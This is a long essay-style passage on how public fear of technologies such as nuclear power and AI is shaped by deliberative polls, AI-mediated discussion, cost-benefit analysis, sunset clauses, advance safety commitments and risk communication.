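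Whether this was an improvement depends on what good judgement means. If it means reflecting a person's considered values, the second questionnaire is better evidence than the first, because the person has heard the other side by then. If it means accuracy, agreement is weak evidence of improvement, since two parties can agree and both be wrong. The participants did learn some facts, but facts alone probably didn't change their minds. In earlier deliberative polls that tested the effect of information separately, people who received only information hardly changed their opinions.

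### Nuclear power and AI

The governments of Japan and South Korea have used the method on nuclear power, a technology that many people fear. In August 2012, seventeen months after the Fukushima accident, 285 Japanese citizens met to discuss how much nuclear power the country should have in 2030. Support for having none rose from 33 per cent in the first survey to 47 per cent in the last. In 2017 South Korea asked 471 citizens whether to finish two half-built reactors. Support for finishing them rose from 37 to 60 per cent, but opposition also rose, from 28 to 40 per cent, because more than a third had been undecided at first. About 53 per cent also wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power.

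So deliberation doesn't reliably make people calmer about reactors or more alarmed by them. The questions were different, and the Koreans knew that their country had already spent a great deal on the two reactors. Many of the Korean participants were willing to finish these two and build fewer later. Fear alone would not predict that combination, because someone who was only afraid would have wanted construction to stop.

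Much of the evidence on AI comes from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, including forums it has run with Meta. In 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*. People who had never used a chatbot were much less willing than users to let one be offensive. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) reports that gaps between users and non-users generally narrowed, with both groups changing their views. If the non-users had been wary only out of ignorance, only their views should have changed.

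Stanford CDDRL's *People Shaping AI* describes a November 2025 forum in which 503 people in the United States and India deliberated online about AI agents, which are systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They became more open to these riskier uses during the discussions, provided that there were privacy safeguards and the user had to approve the final step. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that people consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

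The participants accepted more uses of AI but also asked for more conditions on them. This is evidence that discussion makes people's demand for protection more specific, but not that it increases or reduces that demand. The sponsors also influenced what the forum could find. Meta, Microsoft and four other companies took part, and the forum asked how agents should work. Unlike the Quinnipiac poll, it did not ask whether companies should stop building powerful systems until someone has evaluated them.

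### What happens to fear and loathing

Deliberative polls mainly measure what participants support and seldom measure fear, so there is little direct evidence of whether deliberation reduces it. America in One Room did measure hostility between parties, by asking participants to rate their feelings towards each party on a "thermometer" where higher numbers are warmer. Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. The control group's ratings did not change. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the change to contact between people of equal status who shared a task.

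These are large changes, but 35 out of 100 is still a cool rating. The ratings rose most among people who had started with the most extreme opinions, by 24 points in one group of Republicans. That group had only ten members, and its rating started at 5, so it had little room to fall. The increases also shrank considerably over the next ten months, during a bitter election campaign.

Research outside deliberative polls suggests that fear can make people more willing to learn about an issue. In *Affective Intelligence and Political Judgment* (2000), the political scientists George Marcus, Russell Neuman and Michael MacKuen argued that calm citizens mostly follow habits such as voting for their usual party, while anxious citizens break from habit, look for new information and rely more on what they find. If so, anxious citizens would make rather good participants in a deliberative poll.

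In one experiment described in *Anxious Politics* (2015), Bethany Albertson and Shana Gadarian made some people anxious about immigration and then let everyone browse a website with both threatening and unthreatening stories. The anxious people paid more attention to the threatening stories, remembered more of them and were more likely to agree with them. Someone worried about AI may therefore read a great deal yet become less well informed about the balance of evidence.

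A balanced briefing should reduce this bias because participants can't choose to receive only the alarming information, though they may still remember only that part. Organisers could check for this by measuring participants' anxiety at the start and later testing how much each person recalls from each side.

### Starting from people's feelings

In most public consultations, experts present the risks first and residents react, so an upset resident can seem to be interrupting. In *An Emotional Deliberation Approach to Risk* (2016), Sabine Roeser and her Delft colleague Udo Pesch propose inviting everyone, including engineers and officials, to talk about their emotions from the start. The group would then look for the concerns behind those emotions. The proposal applies Roeser's view that emotions can reveal moral problems.

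At a meeting about a nuclear waste storage site, for example, a resident might say she is angry. When the moderator asks why, she says the government seems to have chosen her town because it is poor. An engineer admits he is proud of the design and hates to hear people call it dangerous. The group can now ask how the government chose the site, a question a briefing on leak rates might never have raised.

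This is still mainly a proposal, and no controlled trial appears to have compared it with an ordinary deliberative poll. A trial would be useful partly because Albertson and Gadarian made people anxious about immigration by asking them to list what worried them about it. A moderator who opens a meeting by asking residents about their fears may also make them anxious, and so more likely to notice the most threatening parts of the briefing they receive next. Roeser and Pesch could answer that their moderator also asks about hope, sympathy and pride, and that other participants will challenge a mistaken fear. A trial could assign some groups to begin with feelings and others to begin with facts, then compare what they learned, which moral concerns they raised and how anxious they were at the end.

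### When discussion makes people more extreme

Cass Sunstein has long warned that discussion can make opinions worse. According to his "law of group polarization", people who lean one way usually lean further that way after talking to one another, because they hear mostly arguments for their side and want the group's approval.

In 2005 Cass Sunstein, David Schkade and Reid Hastie tested the effect of group discussion on people's opinions in Colorado. They recruited 63 people from Boulder, a liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a conservative one, and screened out those who didn't fit their city's reputation. In ten small groups, each from a single city, the participants discussed an international treaty on global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. They recorded their opinions privately before and after their group tried to reach a joint verdict. The Boulder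 groups became more liberal on all three subjects, and the Colorado Springs groups generally became more conservative. The discussions also removed much of the mild disagreement within the groups.

A town meeting of people who all fear a local chemical plant is much like these groups, and so was the residents' campaign at Love Canal.

Fishkin designed deliberative polls to weaken both causes. Random assignment mixes people with different opinions, and the briefing, moderators and panels supply arguments that a group might not think of. Participants don't vote in front of each other, and the group doesn't have to reach a verdict. In Dallas, more than 90 per cent of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group.

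These measures seem to work fairly well. In *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), Robert Luskin, Fishkin and two others examined the small groups in 21 deliberative polls. They found no strong or regular tendency for groups to become more extreme or more uniform in their opinions, or for privileged members to pull the rest towards their own views. Fishkin invented the method and co-wrote much of the research on it, so a similar result from a critic would be stronger evidence.

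Whether discussion brings the parties closer is another limited test of whether it improves judgement. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should also ask whether deliberation changes who agrees with whom. Suppose ten people rate a ban on an AI product from 1 to 10, and after a weekend of deliberation everyone's rating has gone up by one point. They are no more polarized than before, and they stand in the same order, so one persuasive speech could have moved them all. If some ratings had gone up and others down, it would be more plausible that people had weighed the arguments for themselves.

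Random assignment may also offer less protection on AI than it did on immigration, because it works by mixing people who disagree, and most of the public leans the same way on AI. In the Annenberg survey, 65 per cent said the government had done too little to regulate it. If organisers drew groups of 13 at random from such a public, more than a quarter would contain at least ten people with that opinion. Most of the disagreement would have to come from the briefing and the experts.

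### Letting an AI system mediate

Moderators are expensive, and several research teams have tried to replace them with language models. Much of this work builds on the Habermas Machine, a system that researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Each member of a small group writes a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. One model drafts a set of possible group statements, for example 32. Another predicts how each member would rank them, and the system counts these predicted rankings as votes. The members see the leading drafts, choose one and criticise it, and the system revises it. The exercise takes about 15 minutes.

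*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that people preferred the AI system's statements to those of human mediators about 56 per cent of the time. The advantage was modest, but the system took seconds rather than the minutes a person needed. Groups were also less divided afterwards. The first drafts represented majorities and minorities roughly in proportion to their size, while the revised drafts gave minorities extra weight.

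The way preferences are counted affects how much weight strong feelings get. A ranking shows that a frightened woman prefers one statement to another, but not how much the second frightens her. An earlier version of the system could add up how strongly people felt, or consider only the person who disliked a statement most, which is close to maximin. Tessler and colleagues warn that counting strength may reward people who exaggerate. Rankings avoid this problem, but they treat terror and mild distaste alike.

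Some critics object to consensus as a goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises an argument by Volpe, who denies that Habermas wanted people to steer their discussions towards consensus. People can learn a lot from a discussion and still disagree, and a system that looks for the most acceptable wording may hide this. Its users also exchange written comments with a machine instead of talking to one another, so they miss the contact that Fishkin credits with making partisans like each other more.

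Later trials put AI facilitators into live group discussions, with mixed results. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), each member of a group knew facts that the others didn't. Groups with an AI facilitator shared about 2.9 more facts than groups with none, while a human facilitator made no clear difference. This matters for technology policy because a resident may know something about a plant that its engineers don't. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), 879 people decided how to divide money among charities. They preferred having an AI facilitator and felt more included, but they did not take part more equally or agree significantly more. On some topics the facilitator also shifted where the money went, which a regulator would have missed by asking participants only whether they were satisfied.

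People can also discuss policy with a chatbot instead of a group. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx had 4,088 Americans discuss 65 policy proposals with six leading models, and compared the results with four of Stanford's deliberative polls. The models changed people's opinions substantially, and tended to move them in the same direction as the polls had. This is reassuring if deliberative polls are a good standard, but the same result would appear if the models and the polls' briefings shared a political slant, and the comparison can't rule that out.

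### Who comes, what lasts and who listens

Fishkin describes a "trilemma" between giving everyone an equal voice, including as many people as possible, and having them think carefully. An election achieves equality and mass participation, while a deliberative poll achieves equality and careful thought. Holding a deliberative poll in person is expensive because several hundred people need flights and hotels. Meeting online with an automated moderator costs much less but still reaches few voters.

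Even with random sampling, the people who attend structured public discussions are not quite typical, because those invited can decline. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024), the Dallas participants were better educated and slightly more liberal than the controls before the discussion began. California's recent consultation on AI had no random sample. The state opened it to every resident in May 2026, and in October it reported that participants most wanted to hold AI companies accountable for harm, protect people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and set rules for safe use (Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026)). People worried about AI have more reason to volunteer, so a consultation like this can collect good ideas but can't show how common a worry is.

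Most of the changes in Dallas did not last. Fishkin and colleagues combined the 26 polarized proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the average fell from 4.3 to 3.2 over the weekend but had risen to 4.0 ten months later. Across all five subjects, the remaining difference from the control group was small enough to be due to chance.

Voting was a surprising exception. A year after the event, 59 per cent of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31 per cent for Donald Trump, compared with 45 and 41 per cent of the controls. The paper's explanation is that the weekend made participants more interested in politics, and they kept following and learning about the campaign. Participants were also more liberal to begin with, which must account for some of the gap. But a statistical model that allowed for this and many other differences still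 underpredicted support for Biden, mainly among people with middling opinions.

Fishkin argues that it doesn't matter for a consultation if the effects of discussion fade, because its purpose is to record what people think while the arguments are fresh. That is reasonable, but a legislator who follows the participants' advice still has to answer to voters who didn't attend and whose fears haven't changed.

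Colorado shows how little influence a deliberative poll can have. In 2024 the state passed the country's first comprehensive AI law, which required companies to take reasonable care with "high-risk" systems. In October 2025 Stanford brought together 202 Americans, and another 52 people from Colorado, to discuss the law's proposals on workplaces, health care and housing (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*). In a simple comparison of the 52 Colorado participants with the state's 67 controls, a difference would have to be about 18 percentage points to be statistically significant. Meanwhile, the governor had asked business, education and consumer-rights advocates to find a compromise, and their agreement opened the way to a new law, according to TSS Colorado's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations*. Weeks before the original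 law was due to take effect, the state replaced it with a narrower one about transparency and disclosure (Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*).

In September 2026, the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang proposed a global citizens' assembly on how fast AI should develop (Landemore 2026, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*). They argue that companies and governments would slow down if they could trust their rivals to do the same. Outside evaluators could check compliance, but evaluators hired by the companies would not convince a rival government. An assembly independent of companies and governments might be more credible. Its members would still depend on experts to know what was happening inside a laboratory, and neither the American nor the Chinese government would have to act on their advice. Weinberg (2026),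 in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, doubts that democratic institutions can yet govern even the AI tools that such an assembly might use.

Governments are more likely to follow the participants' conclusions if they commit to doing so beforehand. South Korea's president, Moon Jae-in, had campaigned on cancelling the two reactors, but he promised to respect the citizens' decision, and construction resumed. In Japan, the government responded to the 2012 poll and other consultations with a plan to give up nuclear power by the end of the 2030s. It lost an election three months later, and its successor dropped the plan.

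## Rules and ways of informing people that temper a fearful reaction

Officials make most decisions about dangerous technologies through routine procedures rather than citizens' panels like South Korea's, then explain them to people who haven't spent a weekend studying the subject. Some procedures keep a frightened government from acting hastily, and some ways of presenting facts make the public less afraid. But people also neglect serious dangers, and methods that can only calm them will make that neglect worse.

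### Break-even analysis

When nobody knows how likely a disaster is, an analyst can still work out how likely it would have to be for a rule to be worth its cost, as with the closure of Germany's reactors. Suppose a rule costs *C* and removes a share *r* of the chance of a loss *L*. If that chance is *p*, the expected benefit is *p* × *r* × *L*, so the rule pays for itself when

*p* > *C* / (*rL*)

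For example, a rule on advanced AI might cost $2 billion and halve the chance of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion:

- **Break-even chance:** $2 billion ÷ (0.5 × $1 trillion) = 0.4 per cent.

The cost and the chance must cover the same period. An official who can't decide whether the chance is 1 or 10 per cent doesn't need to, because the rule is worth having at either figure. A colleague who thinks it is 0.1 per cent should oppose the rule, and both then know that they disagree about the size of the chance. However, *r* is usually a guess as well. If the rule removed only a twentieth of the chance, the break-even figure would be 4 per cent.

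Americans were terrified of a repeat of the September 11 hijackings. *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security* (Stewart and Mueller, 2013) compares the costs and benefits of three ways to keep hijackers from seizing a plane's controls.

| Measure | Yearly cost | Worth it if, without the measure, an attack would succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Barriers that block the aisle when the cockpit door opens | $13.5 million | once in 200 years |
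| Armed pilots | $22 million | once in 50 years |
| Air marshals | $1.2 billion | more than twice a year |

The calculation favours the barriers and makes the marshals very hard to defend, whereas someone who was simply afraid of hijackers might want all three. The calculation covers only this one kind of attack, though, and marshals may also prevent others.

The White House budget office's 2003 guidance, Circular A-4, already recommends that American agencies use the method when effects they can't quantify are likely to be important. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the office replaced that guidance in 2023 but reinstated it in February 2025.

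Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, suggests how an agency can avoid relying on a hunch. It can look for upper and lower limits on the benefit, or compare the benefit with something that already has an official value, such as preventing one death, which American regulators then valued at $9 million. If neither is possible, it can at least state what would have to be true for the rule to be worthwhile. For example, a $200 million rule to clean up lakes and rivers would have to produce benefits worth $10 million per pond if it improved only 20 small ponds, which is hard to believe, but only $1,000 each if it improved 200,000 bodies of water.

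The method can't determine what a pond should be worth. Legal Planet's *Quantifying the Immeasurable* (2022) describes a project with $60 million in benefits and $55 million in costs that would also kill a thousand sea otters. The project is worthwhile only if an otter is worth less than $5,000. People who agree on every fact can still disagree about whether it is, and about whether the loss *L* should include harm to people not yet born.

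Daniel Farber, a law professor at Berkeley, doubts that agencies can set reliable limits on a risk they can't estimate. In *Breaking Bad?* (2014), he also warns against asking only whether the risk probably exceeds the break-even point. Suppose an agency is 90 per cent sure that the chance of the AI disaster is 0.1 per cent, but sees a 10 per cent probability that it is 5 per cent. The chance is probably below the break-even point of 0.4 per cent, but the probability-weighted average is 0.59 per cent, so the rule is worth having.

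Calm calculation can also show that people are not worried enough. The Stanford economist Charles Jones asked what a selfish American, who cared nothing for future generations, should pay to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts with three rough figures:

- **Effectiveness:** spending 1 per cent more on safety lowers the risk by 0.01 per cent of its current level.
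- **Risk:** 1 per cent over the next two decades.
- **Value of life:** a person's remaining life is worth 180 times what she consumes in a year.

Multiplying them gives 1.8 per cent, roughly the share of national income worth spending each year. Gilson (2026) reports that even 1 per cent would be more than $310 billion. When Jones ran ten million simulations with different inputs, the best amount averaged slightly above 8 per cent, but it was zero in about a third of them because the risk was negligible or the spending didn't work.

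The weakest input in Jones's calculation is how effectively spending reduces risk. Nobody has data on this, so he assumed that spending a full year's national income would remove anywhere from 0 to 99 per cent of the avoidable risk, with every value equally likely. His result shows that avoiding a 1 per cent risk is worth a great deal of money, if money can avoid it. The legal scholar John McGinnis used cost-benefit reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion. According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), he considers the case against regulating AI now to guard against existential risks "overwhelming", since regulation would delay extraordinary benefits. Cost-benefit analysis can therefore correct too much fear or too little, but on AI the answer depends mostly on what the analyst assumes.

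### Handing decisions to expert agencies

Sunstein wants politically insulated experts to do this kind of analysis. Such experts have done best where small failures are common enough to learn from. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for example, oversees American passenger airlines, which went almost sixteen years, from 2009 to 2025, without a crash that killed more than one person. Many people are afraid of flying, and the agency made it very safe without banning much.

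Experts can also fear too little, as the same agency did with the Boeing 737 MAX. After one crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, FAA analysts estimated that the model might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed it. The agency warned pilots but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. A second plane crashed in Ethiopia the following March, bringing the death toll to 346. The FAA grounded the model three days later, after many other countries had.

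Farber lists other disasters that agencies failed to anticipate, including the use of airliners as weapons and the blowout of a deep-water oil rig. He blames habits of mind that Sunstein usually attributes to the public. An agency approves similar projects for years, nothing goes wrong, and its staff conclude that the risk is insignificant. Colleagues who think alike dismiss the one who disagrees, and a definite cost this year seems more important than a possible catastrophe in twenty years. Farber's examples show that agencies insulated from public fear can still become complacent, but they all come from disasters that happened, so they can't show how often agencies get rare risks wrong.

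Kahan objects to delegation because it also lets experts make choices about values. The public may not notice when they make one. The Transportation Department made such a choice openly when it required backup cameras in new cars, even though the cameras would cost $546 million to $620 million and the benefits it could price were only $265 million to $396 million. It explained that the victims were often small children and the driver was sometimes the child's parent. Anyone who read the explanation could disagree with that judgement.

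An agency can hide the choice it is making by leaving out a number. The Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* criticises an Environmental Protection Agency analysis that stated how much a weaker rule would save businesses but gave no figures for the extra deaths and hospital stays. Readers could easily conclude that the rule would cause none. Delegation is therefore easier to defend when the agency must publish what it counted, what it left out and why.

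### Expiry dates, reviews and triggers

Fear is often strongest just after a disaster, when legislators are most willing to pass a law. A sunset clause makes the law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the September 11 attacks and set 16 of its surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. The clause made Congress reconsider those powers, but after a short extension, Congress made 14 of them permanent.

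Utah's sunset clause for AI had more effect. Its 2024 law required some businesses to tell customers when they were dealing with generative AI, and it was due to expire in May 2025. Legislators extended it to 2027 and, in the same session, limited the duty to fewer situations. A sunset clause works well when a fear turns out to be exaggerated, but if a danger grows slowly, a good rule may expire because nobody is alarmed enough to renew it.

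A scheduled review can strengthen a rule as well as weaken it. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its limits on common air pollutants every five years. The agency set a limit for lead in 1978 and didn't change it for thirty years, even as evidence grew that small amounts harm children's brains. In 2008, after environmental campaigners won a court order for an overdue review, it cut the limit by 90 percent. Without the legal deadline, the campaigners' case would have been much weaker.

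SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI, also requires regular review. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and from 2027 a state department must advise each year whether to change that definition. Computing power is a rough guide to danger, since a small model can be harmful and a large one harmless. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that it may be the only workable guide until governments can evaluate the models well. The paper also distinguishes between rules by how much harm a mistake would do. Making the developer of a harmless model register with the government does little damage, but banning the model could do a lot, so a ban needs better evidence.

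Officials and companies can also decide in advance what they will do if a danger reaches a stated level. Choosing the response while calm makes it harder to panic later or to find excuses for doing nothing. In May 2025, a policy of this kind required Anthropic to apply stricter safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model. The company had not established that the model could substantially help someone with basic technical training make a biological or chemical weapon, but it could no longer rule this out. However, Anthropic had written the threshold itself and judged whether the model met it, and earlier that month it had narrowed its security standard to exclude some threats from insiders.

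Advance commitments can also conflict. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses simulations to compare promises that an AI developer might make. A developer that promises both to keep risk below a ceiling and to finish by a certain date may have to break one promise if safety research goes slowly. If it instead reserves a fixed share of computing power for safety research, it keeps its dates but lets the risk vary. In ten versions of the simulation, a minimum share for safety lowered the chance of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points. The direction of this effect is more informative than its size, which depends on how productive safety research is assumed to be. Inspectors might struggle to enforce such a promise, because safety research is hard to tell apart from research that makes models more capable.

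### Numbers, comparisons and silence

In October 1995, British drug regulators warned that a new type of contraceptive pill doubled the risk of dangerous blood clots, and many women stopped taking it. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has pointed out that the doubling was from about 1 in 7,000 women to 2 in 7,000. England and Wales had an estimated 13,000 additional abortions the next year. Pregnancy itself causes more blood clots than the pill does, so some women who stopped probably increased the risk they were trying to avoid.

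When a risk rises from one in 7,000 women to two in 7,000, "one more woman in every 7,000" is as accurate as "double the risk" and much less frightening. Absolute numbers can also increase concern, since a chance of death that seems negligible to one person may mean hundreds of deaths across a country.

Officials who rely on numbers assume that people are afraid because they misjudge the size of the risk. That was true of many women in 1995, but not of the Arizona man who objected that nobody had asked him before testing self-driving cars on his roads.

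Risk comparisons have a similar weakness. An engineer who tells residents that the local plant is less dangerous than driving may give them a good idea of the risk. But residents choose to drive and did not choose the plant, so they may also take this to mean that they have no right to complain. Comparing the plant with its own past record, or with another way of generating the same electricity, avoids most of this problem.

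Sunstein once proposed saying nothing about unlikely dangers because, he argued, discussing them tends to make people more worried, even if most of what they hear is reassuring. In a passage that Kahan quotes, he advised the government to "change the subject" and "let time do the rest". Fear does sometimes fade with time, and most Americans who avoided flying after September 11 eventually flew again. But in Germany, the anti-nuclear movement lasted for decades. Changing the subject also requires officials to be right that the danger is small. If they are wrong, they have kept quiet about a real hazard, and people will have less reason to believe their next reassurance. Silence also does not help when people already ignore a danger.

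### Facts that don't attack anyone's values

To ease disputes between cultural groups, Kahan proposes presenting the facts in a way that each group can accept without giving up its values. For instance, a speaker could present nuclear power as a way to limit global warming. People who admire industry might then take climate change more seriously, and people who distrust industry might listen to evidence that reactors can be safe. The first group would worry more about climate change and the second less about reactors, so the approach can correct both too little fear and too much.

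Some experiments support him. Kahan and colleagues asked about 3,000 people in the United States and England to judge a study on the dangers of climate change. Some first read about geoengineering, meaning technology to cool the planet or remove carbon from the air, and others about strict limits on emissions. Cultural groups disagreed less about the study if they had read about geoengineering. In another experiment, more than 1,500 Americans read experts' arguments about vaccinating girls against HPV, a virus that causes cervical cancer. People with opposing values disagreed less when the experts took the side that readers would not expect from the experts' apparent values.

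These experiments measured opinions shortly after people had read a few paragraphs, with no opponents answering back. Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath had less success in 2016, when they presented climate policy to Americans as good for the economy, health or their communities and support did not noticeably increase. Kahan called it "an open question" whether his approach can succeed. The approach also raises a question of honesty. A speaker who mentions geoengineering because it is a serious option is informing people, but one who mentions it only to make them receptive is managing their reaction, and they may resent it if they find out.

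### Telling people what they can do

Health campaigners often frighten people on purpose, so they have studied fear more practically than most regulators. In 1965 the psychologist Howard Leventhal and his colleagues gave Yale students booklets about tetanus, some with gruesome pictures. The more frightening booklets changed what students said they intended to do, but not how many got vaccinated. Some students also received a campus map showing the health centre and help planning when to go. About 28 per cent of them got vaccinated, compared with 3 per cent of those who read about the danger but had no plan. The groups were small. Students who received the plan without any warning about tetanus did not go, so some fear seems to have been necessary.

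Later theories explain this as an attempt by frightened people to control either the danger or their fear. People who know an effective step will probably take it, while those who don't may calm themselves by deciding that the warning is exaggerated. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 127 papers covering more than 27,000 people. Frightening messages had an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations on attitudes, intentions and behaviour when they included something people could do, and 0.21 when they did not. A stricter review in 2013 found only six experiments that varied both the threat and the advice and then measured behaviour. In these experiments, a greater threat changed people's behaviour only if they believed they could do something about it.

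The two reviews disagree about whether fear alone achieves anything, but both favour giving people a useful step to take. This is easy for tetanus, where people can get vaccinated, and hard for AI, because individuals have no equivalent protection against a badly designed system. A warning about human extinction that offers no such step may produce little besides worry or disbelief. Jack Clark's speech was better in this respect because he also told his audience to demand that AI companies publish data. However, such demands are much less certain to work than a tetanus vaccine, and most of the experiments concerned personal health, so their results may not apply to political action.

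### Trust in authorities

People also judge a risk by whether they trust whoever is in charge of it. In a 2000 study, Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich found that trust in the authorities was associated with lower estimates of risk mainly among people who felt they knew little about the hazard. This finding suggests that officials should worry most about trust when a technology is new and unfamiliar.

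The study had only 90 participants, all students. *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge* (Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues, 2024) repeated it with 1,070 people in the United States, Germany and the Netherlands, who rated 33 risks from bicycles to nuclear weapons. Trust again went with lower perceived risk, but the link was slightly stronger in people who felt well informed, the opposite of the original finding. When trust was one standard deviation higher, perceived risk was 0.18 standard deviations lower among people who felt they knew more than usual, and 0.15 lower among those who felt they knew less. That difference is too small to matter much in practice, but it gives officials no reason to think that informed citizens care less about whether they can trust a regulator.

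Pauer and colleagues also found that trust mattered a little more when people felt they had too little personal control over a hazard. The effect was again small (0.13 against 0.10), and they had not planned this analysis in detail beforehand, so the finding needs a separate test. If it holds up, trust in authorities may matter more for a power station that residents can't influence than for a bicycle they can choose not to ride.

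The study can't show that trust makes people feel safer, since people who already think a hazard is minor may trust its regulators for that reason. Even if trust does reduce fear, that is an improvement only when the authorities deserve to be trusted. Greater trust in the regulators who approved Fukushima's low sea wall would not have helped the public.
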